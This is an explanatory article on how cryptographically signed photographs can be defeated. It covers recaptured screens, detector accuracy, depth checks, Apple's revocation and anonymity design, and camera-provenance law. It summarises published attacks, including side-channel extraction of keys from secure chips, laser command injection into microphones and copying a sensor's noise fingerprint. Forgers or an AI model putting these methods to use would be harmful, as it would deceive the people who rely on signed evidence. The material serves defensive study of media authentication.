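By 2019, people had long tried to fool face-recognition systems with recapture, by holding up printed photographs. Liu and colleagues explain that few had bothered to use it on human viewers because, as long as nobody expected a signature, a forger could simply publish the fake.

In a staged scene, the sensor records real objects that somebody has arranged to mislead, such as a dented car pushed up against a wall. A test for recapture can look for the screen or sheet of paper in front of the camera. But a staged car accident has a real car at the right distance, with real shadows, so it should pass that test. iClarified notes that Apple's reference images can show what the sensor recorded but not whether the scene was staged.

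Golaszewski and colleagues distinguish provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which includes whether its content truthfully represents real events. Detecting recapture improves the evidence about provenance, because it shows whether another picture came before the signed one. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out that the event and its caption still need independent corroboration. For a staged scene, that means other people's recordings, witnesses, or an earlier picture of the same car.

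A partial recapture combines a real scene with a recaptured one. For example, a real person might stand in front of a large screen showing a famous place, which suggests that the person was there. Liu and colleagues also separate misleading recaptures from malicious ones. Someone who photographs television coverage of an important event may mislead people unintentionally if the picture happens to leave out the frame of the set, but not if the television is plainly visible.

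### Traces that a screen leaves

A display and a camera sensor each have a grid of pixels. When a camera photographs a display and the two grids have nearly the same spacing at the sensor, broad bands called moiré patterns appear in the photograph. If 104 columns of screen pixels fall across 100 columns of sensor pixels, the photograph can show 4 bands.

Edges become softer as well, because the picture has passed through a camera twice. Blur from two passes adds roughly as

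$$b = \sqrt{b_1^2 + b_2^2},$$

so two passes that each spread an edge over one pixel together spread it over about 1.4. Miao, Zheng and Jin (2022), in *Learning Feature Disentanglement and Dynamic Fusion for Recaptured Image Forensic*, add less subtle clues: reflections on the glass, the edge of the device, or a mouse cursor that somebody forgot to move.

The most recent edge-based detector comes from Deakin University in Australia. Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues (2026) designed it, in *Mitigating S-RAHA*, to stop people on dating apps from using a second phone to photograph a private picture and forward the copy. Checking signed news photographs poses the same technical problem, because the detector has to tell an original photograph from a photograph of a screen.

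The team's neural network starts with standard filters that respond to sharp changes in brightness. On a single row of pixels, one of these filters, the Laplacian, adds a pixel's two neighbours and subtracts twice the pixel itself. Its strongest response is 100 for a sharp edge with values 0, 0, 100, 100, but only 33 for a softened edge with values 0, 0, 33, 67, 100, 100. The network learns its remaining filters from examples.

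For those examples, the team collected 1,500 original smartphone photographs and made 1,500 recaptures by displaying originals on LCD and OLED screens and photographing the screens. The team varied the lighting, angle and distance, and set aside 450 pictures for testing, half of them recaptures. The phones in the test set were the iPhone 12 and 13, Samsung's Galaxy S21 and S22, and Google's Pixel 6.

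The edge-based network, which was designed around one known physical clue, classified 445 of the 450 correctly (98.89%). ResNet-18, a widely used general network that the team retrained on the same pictures, classified 424 correctly (94.22%), so the edge-based network made about a fifth as many mistakes. It was also smaller, with 8.7 million adjustable numbers against 11.7 million, and faster, taking 450 milliseconds per picture on an ordinary processor instead of 680.

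The team reports that the edge-based network missed about 2 of the 225 recaptures and wrongly rejected about 4 of the 225 originals. That makes six errors, one more than the overall score implies. The rejected originals were mostly very blurred, heavily compressed, or taken through glass. The misses involved high-end displays, and the team thinks such cases are close to the theoretical limit of detection.

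False alarms matter more when recaptures are rare. If a picture desk receives 10,000 signed photographs and 10 are recaptures, then at the reported error rates the detector would flag all or nearly all of the 10, along with about 178 genuine photographs. Only about one flag in 19 would be correct, so an editor would have to treat a flag as a reason to look more closely. The proposed app instead blocks flagged pictures from being sent, although the team also suggests having a person review doubtful cases.

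The paper's title calls the system on-device, but the working prototype was a website that sent each picture to a server for checking. Running the network on phones is still a plan.

Miao and colleagues, at the Chinese company Ant Group, tested their detector on a much larger collection of 75,000 recaptured and 75,000 normal images from real use. Of the images it flagged, 98.1% were recaptures (its precision), and it found 95.3% of all the recaptures (its recall). Four older methods had 94.2% to 96.8% precision on the same collection. Leaving out the part of the network that detects moiré lowered precision by 1.5 percentage points, more than leaving out any other part. However, people who leave a cursor or the edge of a laptop in the picture aren't trying hard to hide the screen, so the collection is a better guide to everyday cheating than to careful political forgery.

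### Unfamiliar cameras and screens

Sood and colleagues drew their test and training pictures from the same collection, so the 98.89% result doesn't show how well the network would handle a phone or screen it wasn't trained on. This matters because a signed picture from a stranger could be taken with any camera and show any screen. They say that DSLR cameras and printed photographs need further testing.

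Mehta, Sagar and Kumari (2024), in *Domain Generalized Recaptured Screen Image Identification Using SWIN Transformer*, measured this problem directly with three public collections:

- NTU-ROSE, from 2010, has 2,776 recaptures of three LCD monitors between 17 and 19 inches, made with three cameras.
- ICL, from 2015, has 1,400 recaptures of a single 23-inch monitor, made with nine cameras.
- Mturk, from 2018, has 3,873 recaptures involving 129 screens and 119 cameras, and also includes prints, scans and screen grabs.

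Mehta and colleagues trained several detectors on two of the collections and tested them on the third. Their own detector uses a Swin transformer, a network that compares neighbouring patches of a picture at several scales. The table shows the percentage of pictures each detector classified correctly.

| Detector | Trained and tested on the same collection | Tested on unseen NTU-ROSE | Tested on unseen ICL | Tested on unseen Mturk |
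|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin transformer | 94.5 to 99.8 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 57.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.5 to 84.2 | 75.8 | 78.0 | 56.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.1 to 81.3 | 55.1 | 68.0 | 56.1 |
| Texture measurements with a simple classifier | 93.5 to 99.0 | 57.1 | 50.5 | 52.1 |

Every method got worse on a collection it hadn't seen. The texture method went from nearly perfect to little better than guessing, presumably because it had learned the texture of particular monitors and cameras. The Swin transformer did best throughout, but on the most varied collection it was right only 57.2% of the time, hardly better than ResNet-50.

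The detectors' scores in the first column may be too high. For NTU-ROSE, the paper lists 3,245 training pictures and 4,057 test pictures, a ratio of almost exactly four to five, and the other two collections have the same ratio. The listed test sets therefore appear to be the whole collections, including the pictures used for training. If so, part of the fall comes from inflated starting scores, but the results on unseen collections aren't affected.

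All three collections are also old. A detector trained on 17-inch office monitors may miss a recording of a recent 4K OLED television, because sharper displays leave fainter traces. Mehta and colleagues limited their claims to LCD screens and left printers and high-quality projection for later work.

### Measuring distance as well as light

A camera that measures distance can detect a recaptured television screen even if the colours are perfect, because the screen is flat and most scenes aren't. An older approach, *DoFNet* (2020), needs no special sensor. It was aimed at fraud in online sales and compares two shots taken at different focal lengths, because background blur changes differently for real objects than for a picture of them.

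Sony has put a depth check into products. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* acknowledges that a signature alone can't show whether the camera recorded a real three-dimensional subject or a picture on a monitor. Sony's cameras therefore store depth information with the photograph, which Digital Camera World's *Real cameras can actually fight AI fakes using autofocus* traces to the autofocus system. A lens can provide two slightly different views of a scene, one through each side, and comparing them gives distance much as two eyes do. In the simplest case, a point at distance *Z* shifts between views that are *b* apart by

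$$\delta = \frac{f\,b}{Z},$$

where *f* is the focal length. Objects at 1, 2 and 4 metres shift by amounts in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. If all three appear on a screen facing the camera, they shift by the same amount.

The image and the depth data come from the same sensor along the same line of sight. Sony's check also covers video, except on the PXW-Z300 camcorder. News organisations run it on a paid website and can publish a link to the result for readers. Sony calls the check highly accurate but publishes no error rates with that claim, so nobody can compare it with the academic systems.

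Liu and colleagues published error rates for *Scoop*, which uses the time-of-flight sensor found in some phones. The sensor sends out light and times its return. The distance is *Z* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the round-trip time. Light returns from a screen 2 metres away after about 13 billionths of a second, whatever the screen displays.

Flatness alone isn't suspicious, because walls, floors and tabletops are flat too. *Scoop* therefore compares the depth map from the phone's sensor with one that a neural network estimates from the photograph alone. A good recapture fools that network much as it fools a person. The networks the team tried recognised a television as a flat surface when its edge was visible, but when it wasn't, they all produced depth maps of a room. Where the two maps disagree, *Scoop* marks that part of the picture in red and leaves the viewer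 to decide what the mismatch means.

The team tested *Scoop* with three large televisions (an 85-inch Samsung LCD, a 77-inch LG OLED and a 65-inch TCL mini-LED), an Epson projector, and life-size cardboard cutouts of people. The paper describes 78 recaptures and 44 ordinary scenes, photographed and filmed with an iPhone 14 Pro and a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus.

| | Recaptures detected | False alarms on ordinary scenes |
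|---|---|---|
| iPhone 14 Pro | 94.81% | 0.02% as printed, probably about 2% |
| iPhone 14 Pro with less detailed depth data | 90.91% | 17.78% |
| Galaxy S20 Plus | 74.03% | 17.78% |

The false-alarm rate for the iPhone can't be 0.02%, because one mistake in 44 scenes is already over 2%. The other percentages fit 77 recaptures and 45 ordinary scenes. One error in 45 is 0.022, so somebody probably added a percent sign to the fraction without converting it. A 2% error rate is still good, but with so few scenes it is only a rough estimate.

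The gap between the phones is large. The Samsung's sensor infers distance by comparing the phase of outgoing and returning light, which makes it more prone to errors from reflections. The team also had to align it with the camera by hand, while Apple's comes calibrated. The second row of the table suggests that resolution matters too, because the same iPhone pictures produced many more false alarms when the team reduced the detail in the depth map. How well a depth check works therefore depends on the phone's sensor, and many phones have no depth sensor.

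It also takes time and storage. Analysing one iPhone picture took an average of 69 seconds on a computer with a powerful graphics card, and the depth map added about 27% to the size of the photograph. The team expects that a server could do the analysis once and attach the result.

Depth can't expose a recording of a screen that shows an altered contract, because a real contract is just as flat. The two maps match, and *Scoop* detects nothing wrong. Documents like this are some of the most tempting targets for forgery. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* lists payment records, contracts and clinical records among the images that can trigger a transfer of money, an approval or medical care. The phones' depth sensors also reached only about 8 metres, and the team didn't test curved or specially shaped displays.

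The depth map needs the same protection as the picture, or somebody could replace it. *Scoop* stores it with the signed record, and the proposed editing rules allow depth data only to be removed. If an editor crops the photograph, the software crops the depth map to match. If an editor adds an object, the software erases the depth data for that area, leaving it suspiciously flat.

### Sound from a loudspeaker

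Microphones have the same problem and fewer defenses against it. A single microphone records only the air pressure at one point over time. A loudspeaker playing a cloned voice changes that pressure just as a person speaking does, and a signing chip will sign the recording. There is no depth map to check it against. A device with several microphones could estimate the direction of a sound, but someone can put the loudspeaker where a person would stand.

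Kherraz expects loudspeakers to leave traces that an AI model could learn to recognise even when people can't hear them, but reports no test. Loudspeakers alter the sound they play, particularly in the bass, and a recording made in one room and played in another carries echoes from both rooms. Experiments would have to show whether those clues survive a good loudspeaker and a compressed phone recording, and the results for screens are a reason not to rely on tests with familiar equipment. A device like OriginStory avoids the question by using body sensors to measure the person speaking.

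### An easier problem or the old contest

Kherraz calls recapture a potential major flaw in signing at capture, but argues that detecting it is a much narrower and easier problem than detecting all AI-generated media. A recapture detector only has to recognise screens, prints, projections and loudspeakers, however the content was made, while a detector of AI media has to keep up with every new generator. Kherraz also suggests storing depth data, as Sony now does.

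*Chimera*, by Park, Vilesov and colleagues, draws the opposite conclusion. Signing was meant to avoid the endless contest between forgers and deepfake detectors. If a forger can get a fake signed by recapturing it, a signature gives no more assurance than the detectors do. The team, from the University of California, Los Angeles, reports using ordinary cameras and displays to produce signed fakes that fooled both deepfake detectors and recapture detectors at a high rate.

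Park and colleagues acknowledge that the forger now has to fool two kinds of detectors at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a deepfake detector misses 30% of fakes, a recapture detector misses 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then only 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5% of fakes get past both. The weak point is the assumption that the mistakes are unrelated, which may hold for someone who casually photographs a screen but fails for a forger who works on fooling both detectors together, as Park and colleagues did.

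The published results support Kherraz's word "narrower" more than "tractable". Sood and colleagues' small network does very well on familiar phones and screens, so the traces exist and software can detect them. Mehta and colleagues' tests show how much performance can drop on new equipment, and manufacturers keep releasing displays with fainter traces. For this reason, Liu and colleagues doubt that anyone can train one model to recognise every display.

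Depth checks have a better foundation, because they measure something that a flat screen doesn't reproduce, but they aren't immune to attack. *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection* (2026), presented at a security workshop in August, found fundamental limitations in checks that take their depth from a separate infrared sensor, and proposed taking it from the picture's own sensor. In the team's tests, the new check caught every recapture and accepted every genuine image, though even 100 tests without a miss would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. Defenders can also add new physical measurements to the camera, which a program that examines a finished picture can't do.

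How long a check stays useful also depends on who runs it. Boneh and colleagues explained in 2019 that detectors of synthetic media become less effective because forgers can keep improving their fakes against them, provided they can learn enough about how the detector responds. Young and colleagues have the same concern about watermarks and want extra safeguards before anyone opens a watermark detector to the public. Sony's depth check is on a paid website, which keeps most outsiders from using it, but readers then have to accept the newsroom's report of the result.

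## What must be trusted: the sensor, its maker and the withdrawal of keys

A viewer who accepts a signed picture trusts whoever designed the sensor, the factory that certified it, everyone who has had the camera since, and the company that decides when to withdraw a key. The trusted-sensor assumption combines five premises, any of which can fail while the others hold.

| Premise | Who could break it | Pictures in doubt |
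|---|---|---|
| The chip made its own key and has never released it | An owner with a laboratory, or someone who finds a flaw in the chip's design or the signature algorithm | One camera's pictures, or every picture from a model if the design is at fault |
| The maker certified only real sensors | An employee, an intruder in the maker's systems, or a government with power over the maker | Possibly all of the maker's, since outsiders can't tell a false certificate from a true one |
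| The chip is intact and runs approved firmware | The owner, a repairer, or anyone who has had the camera for a while | One camera's pictures, or a whole model's if the firmware has a flaw |
| The sensor's input is physical | Someone who can interfere with the sensor's electronics from outside | Usually one recording at a time |
| The maker finds failures and announces them | The maker, by missing a failure or hiding it | Everything a failure has touched, until someone announces it |

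Recapture breaks none of these premises.

The premise about certification is the hardest for outsiders to check, because nobody outside Apple can confirm that every certified key belongs to a sensor. Someone who copied Apple's factory records couldn't sign anything with them, because Apple never receives the private half of a sensor's key. Apple also signs every developed reference image with the same key, so a thief who stole that key could put all those images in doubt.

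Website certificates have already failed in this way. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued them, and created more than 500 false ones. Somebody used a false Google certificate to spy on people in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but didn't tell the public, who learned of it at the end of August after a user in Iran noticed the certificate. Browser makers then rejected all of DigiNotar's certificates, including the legitimate ones, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. A false sensor certificate might go unnoticed for longer, because no website owner or visitor would be watching for it.

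### Getting keys out of secure chips

Researchers have repeatedly extracted keys from chips that makers sold as secure. They usually measure information that the chip leaks as it runs, such as the time it takes to sign or the faint electromagnetic signals it emits, rather than attack the mathematics. Others open the chip and examine the circuits directly.

Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2020), in *TPM-FAIL*, measured how long two widely used trusted platform modules took to sign and found that the time depended slightly on secret values. The team recovered a 256-bit signing key from Intel's module after about 1,300 signatures, in less than two minutes. Recovering a key from an STMicroelectronics module, which had passed an independent security certification, took up to 40,000 signatures.

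Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab found a similar flaw in Infineon security chips. *EUCLEAK* (2024) shows that one step of the chips' elliptic-curve signing took a varying amount of time. With a device in hand, Roche could recover the device's key from a few minutes of electromagnetic measurements. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 high-level security evaluations. It affected YubiKeys, small devices that people use to log in to accounts, and their maker couldn't update the ones already sold.

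A signing sensor is in one respect more vulnerable than a login device, because its owner may be the forger. A thief has to take a YubiKey from its owner without being noticed, but a forger who owns the camera can make it sign as many pictures as the measurements require. The equipment for Roche's attack cost around $11,000, which is too much for someone faking a photo of a dented car but not for an intelligence service or a business that sells signed fakes.

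In Apple's system, an extracted sensor key isn't enough to forge a picture, because the Secure Enclave also has to sign and every negative has to pass through Apple's servers. A sensor that suddenly produced thousands of pictures a day might attract attention there. A flaw in P-256 would be worse, because a forger wouldn't need to touch a chip and no single sensor would stand out. Apple's sensor went on sale only in September 2026, so outside laboratories have had little time to examine it.

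### Feeding a sensor false signals

Some attacks don't need the key because they change what the sensor measures. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues, 2020) describes microphones that respond to light as if it were sound. The team varied the brightness of a laser to match a spoken command and aimed it at phones and smart speakers, in one case from 110 metres away, and the devices carried out the commands. A chip that signed the microphone's output would have signed those commands too.

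Accelerometers can also give false readings. In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues played sounds at 20 models of these movement sensors, from five makers. They could push the readings of 75% of the models off their true values and control the output of 65%.

Cameras seem harder to fool with injected signals. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2022), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, used electromagnetic interference to change the brightness of individual pixels, and showed this could disrupt a barcode scanner. But most phones use a different type of sensor, and changing a barcode is much easier than creating a convincing street scene. Photographing a screen is a much easier way to get a camera to sign a fake picture. Injected signals are a more serious worry for microphones, because a short phrase is enough to change what a recording seems to prove.

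### Sensor pattern noise

If somebody has copied a camera's key, the sensor can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the key. Tiny manufacturing differences make each pixel respond to light slightly differently. One may always read 1% too high and its neighbour 0.5% too low. Forensic analysts call this pattern photo response non-uniformity (PRNU), and have used it for about twenty years to link pictures to cameras.

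If *I*₀ is the light that reached a pixel and *K* is its error, the camera records roughly (1 + *K*)*I*₀ plus ordinary noise. To estimate *K*, a program smooths each picture to get a cleaner version *D*, subtracts that from the original to get a residual *R*, and combines several pictures:

$$\hat K = \frac{\sum_{l} R_l D_l}{\sum_{l} D_l^2}.$$

Suppose one pixel has smoothed values of 100 and 200 in two pictures, and a residual of 1.5 in both. The top of the fraction is 150 + 300 = 450 and the bottom is 10,000 + 40,000 = 50,000, so the pixel reads about 0.9% too high. The estimates for all pixels together form the camera's fingerprint. The analyst then scores how well the residual of a disputed picture matches the fingerprint. A common rule is to accept any score above 60.

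This rule is unreliable for modern phones because their software adds patterns that are the same in every phone of a model. In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) tested 30 phones from Apple, Google and Samsung, using 20 pictures from each to build the fingerprint and another 20 to test it. To keep false matches to 5%, they had to raise the threshold to between 213 and 2,652, depending on the model and software version. At those thresholds, the method recognised as few as 11.2% of the pictures that a phone had taken.

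The team's solution is to subtract the average score of the other phones with the same model and software:

$$\Delta s = s_{\text{candidate}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i.$$

Suppose a picture taken by phone A scores 1,600 against A, 1,500 against phone B and 1,550 against phone C. The old rule accepts all three. After subtracting the average of the other two scores, A gets 1,600 − 1,525 = 75, B gets 1,500 − 1,575 = −75 and C gets 0, so only A stands out.

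| Phones | Pictures correctly matched, standard score | Pictures correctly matched, corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, three iOS versions | 11.2% to 32.5% | 77.5% to 93.8% |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro and Pro XL | 50.8% to 52.5% | 60.0% to 77.5% |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, three software versions | 30.0% to 51.7% | 44.0% to 70.0% |

Both columns use a 5% false match rate, which Loison and colleagues say is too high for real cases. In a search through 10,000 phones, it would mean 500 false matches. The team also had at most six phones with the same model and software, and the phone that took the picture was always among the candidates. Its presence helps the corrected score, because when the program tests a wrong phone, the right one is among those it subtracts, which usually pushes the result below zero. An investigator without the right phone would lose that advantage. The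 team also didn't test zoomed pictures or unusual camera modes.

Even so, the study is good evidence that the fingerprint survives phone processing, so an investigator can use it to test a suspicious signature. If a signed picture lacks the fingerprint of the camera that supposedly took it, the picture probably didn't come from that camera's sensor. Horshack's pug, which entered the Nikon as data and not as light, should have failed a careful test of this type. A photograph of a screen would pass, because the sensor did record it.

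However, a forger with enough pictures from a camera can estimate its fingerprint and copy it into a fake. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen (2011), in *Defending Against Fingerprint-Copy Attack in Sensor-Based Camera Identification*, developed a test that can expose the copying, provided the investigator has some of the pictures the forger used.

### Apple's score and its power to revoke

Apple's confidence score also depends on physical signs of a real sensor. Rechsteiner says a neural network calculates it. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, says Apple also keeps a running score for each sensor. If a series of pictures from one camera drifts too far from what its sensor should produce, Apple can revoke them all.

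Apple keeps the workings of the model private. Gregory considers this defensible because publishing them would help forgers, but it also prevents outsiders from measuring how often the model is wrong. If it wrongly rejected one genuine picture in 10,000, it would reject 1,000 of every ten million genuine pictures that photographers developed. A running score makes it less likely that one odd frame will discredit a camera, but an ageing or damaged sensor might also drift. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the analysis looks for pictures of screens.

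TechSpot reports that Apple can withdraw a single reference image or every image from one sensor. Each image has its own identifier for this purpose. According to Apple's explanation, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, a revocation service keeps a private record of which sensor produced which image but never has access to the image data. The viewer's device compares the identifier with a list it already holds, so Apple doesn't learn which picture anyone is looking at.

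This improves on C2PA, whose tools may skip revocation checks. It also lets Apple withdraw one camera's pictures, whereas Nikon had to withdraw the pictures of every customer who had used its service. But a device can only check against the last copy of the list it received, and revocation doesn't affect a screenshot that has lost its signature.

The power to revoke pictures also puts the people who took them at risk. One commenter on Schneier's post worried that an opponent could compromise a journalist's phone to invalidate all its evidence. Apple could limit the damage by revoking only the pictures taken after the compromise, since every negative has a time bracket. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026), based on a privacy notice in a test version of iOS, reported that Apple can refuse new images from a suspect sensor and revoke its earlier ones.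 A photographer who depends on those pictures in court would want to know who decides, on what evidence, and whether anyone can appeal.

### Tracing a bad camera without exposing its owner

If a camera has its own public certificate and signs one fake, anyone can search for other pictures with the same certificate and treat them with suspicion. But the police in a repressive state can do the same search with the certificate of an arrested person's phone, and link that person to a picture of a protest.

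In a passage that Schneier quotes, Apple says that photographers in places such as conflict zones shouldn't have to give up their anonymity to prove that a picture is authentic. Schneier writes in his summary that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone, but a commenter pointed out that Apple promises the opposite. According to Rechsteiner, Apple's time-stamp requests also hide the phone's internet address from the service that answers them.

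Like Google's single-use keys, this protection hinders outside investigators. Only Apple can find the other pictures that a compromised iPhone took, so a journalist who proves that one reference image is false has to ask Apple to look for others and accept its answer.

The anonymity also has limits:

- An undeveloped negative can give the photographer away. Another commenter on Schneier's post quotes Apple's warning that a photo shared before development may include the phone's serial number. It may also include the full frame, even if the photographer had zoomed in to leave something out.
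- A published picture presumably carries the identifier that Apple's private record lists. A court order or an intruder could then connect the picture to a phone.
- The pixels may contain the sensor's fingerprint. Loison and colleagues found a device-specific pattern in ordinary iPhone pictures after heavy processing, and Apple's development processes a reference image much less. An analyst with 20 other pictures from a suspect's phone might therefore find a match. Nobody should rely on the promise of unlinkable images until independent researchers have tested developed ones.

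States do take an interest in this. Two members of Loison's team work at the French defence ministry's AI agency.

*Semantic Non-Assembly* (Ryan, 2026) proposes a way to avoid a record like Apple's. The camera sends a hash of the picture and an encrypted device credential through separate channels. One organisation checks that the credential belongs to a registered camera, and another publishes the hash. No single organisation holds both the camera's identity and the hash in readable form, so someone who breaks into one of them can't connect a picture to a camera. Ryan verified the protocol's main privacy properties with ProVerif, a program that checks whether an attacker could learn a secret from a protocol's messages.

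The guarantee fails if two of the organisations cooperate, so they must be independent of each other. A camera maker that also ran the register would remove most of the protection. Ryan includes an optional way to trace a camera under legal process, and says that adding it reduces privacy to a limited but real extent. Zero-knowledge proofs could hide the camera's identity without dividing roles among organisations, but Ryan estimates that a camera's processor would need seconds to minutes to produce each proof.

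The right balance depends on the user. Another of Schneier's commenters noted that a whistleblower wants no link to the picture, while a photographer who sells pictures wants proof of having taken them. A public certificate is useful to the photographer but dangerous to the whistleblower, so one setting for all cameras will probably suit neither well.

### Witnesses without a signing camera

Anonymity doesn't help a witness whose phone can't sign. *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), a report by the human rights organisation WITNESS, examined trusted capture tools seven years before Apple's launch. It presents a series of dilemmas, starting with who might be excluded. Others concern surveillance, people's willingness to speak, and access to justice. The report also covers what happens if the ticks that mark verified media don't work, or "work too well".

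A tick can cause harm if people start to distrust media without one, a danger that Microsoft's study also described. The people most affected are likely to be poor and remote communities, which get new phones last, and people who turn signing off for their safety. WITNESS describes how the storage of extra data can also affect safety. A phone's ordinary camera app may store it unencrypted, while an app called Tella encrypts it and keeps the picture out of the main gallery, which can protect someone whose phone is searched at a checkpoint.

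Hamilton and Okeowo (2025) raise the same concern about legal evidence in the Chicago Journal of International Law. They warn that verification tools built by experts in rich countries could weaken the ability of communities in danger to establish the truth themselves. They want more kinds of tools and want those communities to have a say in them. One of their examples is a WITNESS-supported project that built up the skills of Rohingya people and relied on their expertise.

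In December 2024, before any phone signed its pictures in the sensor, Gillmor and Stanley (2024), of the American Civil Liberties Union, called content authentication technologies "futile". Their judgment seems too strong for a news agency that needs to show that its pictures are its own, but it is more persuasive as a warning against using signatures to sort the public's pictures into true and false.

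### California's rules for camera makers

In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed AB 853, which extends an earlier act on AI transparency to still and video cameras, phones with cameras or microphones, and voice recorders. For any model first produced for sale in the state on or after 1 January 2028, the maker must let users include a hidden disclosure of origin in what they record, and the device must include it by default. The disclosure must give the maker's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date.

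From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards and show users what they find. They may not knowingly remove that data. Each violation can cost a company $5,000.

AB 853 requires much less than Apple's system provides. A device's name and version identify a model and not a particular camera, so the law doesn't force makers to reveal photographers' identities. It also doesn't require the sensor to sign anything. Makers must comply only as far as is technically feasible and compatible with established standards, and a C2PA record that the camera's software writes after developing the image would probably be enough. A Z6 III with its 2025 flaw could include all the information the law requires and still sign a fake image.

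The law's main effect may be to make records common. Makers rarely design a separate phone for one state, so new phones elsewhere will probably have the feature too. People will keep using old phones for years after 2028, especially in poorer countries.

### Ten thousand contested pictures

An invented example shows how much a signature can help or mislead. Suppose people are arguing about 10,000 pictures, 5,000 genuine and 5,000 fake. Cameras have signed 1,000 of the genuine ones. In one case forgers get signatures on 10 fakes, and in the other on 200.

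| | 10 fakes signed | 200 fakes signed |
|---|---|---|
| Signed pictures | 1,000 genuine, 10 fake | 1,000 genuine, 200 fake |
| Chance that a signed picture is genuine | 99% | 83% |
| Unsigned pictures | 4,000 genuine, 4,990 fake | 4,000 genuine, 4,800 fake |
| Chance that an unsigned picture is genuine | 44% | 45% |

If 10 fakes are signed, a signature is strong evidence that a picture is genuine. If 200 are signed, one signed picture in six is fake, even though 96% of the fakes are still unsigned. A missing signature is weak evidence in either case. It lowers the chance that a picture is genuine from 50% to about 45%, and anyone who rejects all unsigned pictures will reject 4,000 genuine ones.

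Revocation can repair much of the damage if the maker can trace the fakes to particular sensors. Suppose 190 of the 200 signed fakes came from four phones, which also took 8 of the genuine pictures. After the maker revokes those four sensors, 992 genuine pictures and 10 fakes still have valid signatures, so about 99% of the pictures with valid signatures are again genuine. The owners of the other 8 genuine pictures can no longer use the signatures as proof. If the maker couldn't tell one sensor from another, it would have to revoke all 1,200 signatures or let the 190 fakes keep theirs.

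The share of pictures that are genuine also matters. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 were genuine, and genuine and fake pictures were signed at the same rates as in the second case, there would be 200 signed genuine pictures and 360 signed fakes. Only about 36% of the signed pictures would then be genuine. A signature may therefore be poor evidence in a propaganda campaign that produces nine fakes for every real photograph, even if it is good evidence in an ordinary news archive.

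Suppose that signing becomes common, as it may after 2028, and 4,500 of the 5,000 genuine pictures carry a signature, as do 10 of the fakes. That leaves 500 genuine pictures and 4,990 fakes unsigned, so an unsigned picture has only a 9% chance of being genuine. A platform might reasonably decide to hide unsigned pictures.

But the 500 genuine unsigned pictures aren't spread evenly across regions. Suppose 200 of them, and 200 of the unsigned fakes, come from a region where nobody owns a signing phone. A missing signature there is no evidence that a picture is fake, and an unsigned picture is still 50% likely to be genuine. A platform that applied the 9% figure to that region would misjudge pictures from people who had no way to sign them.
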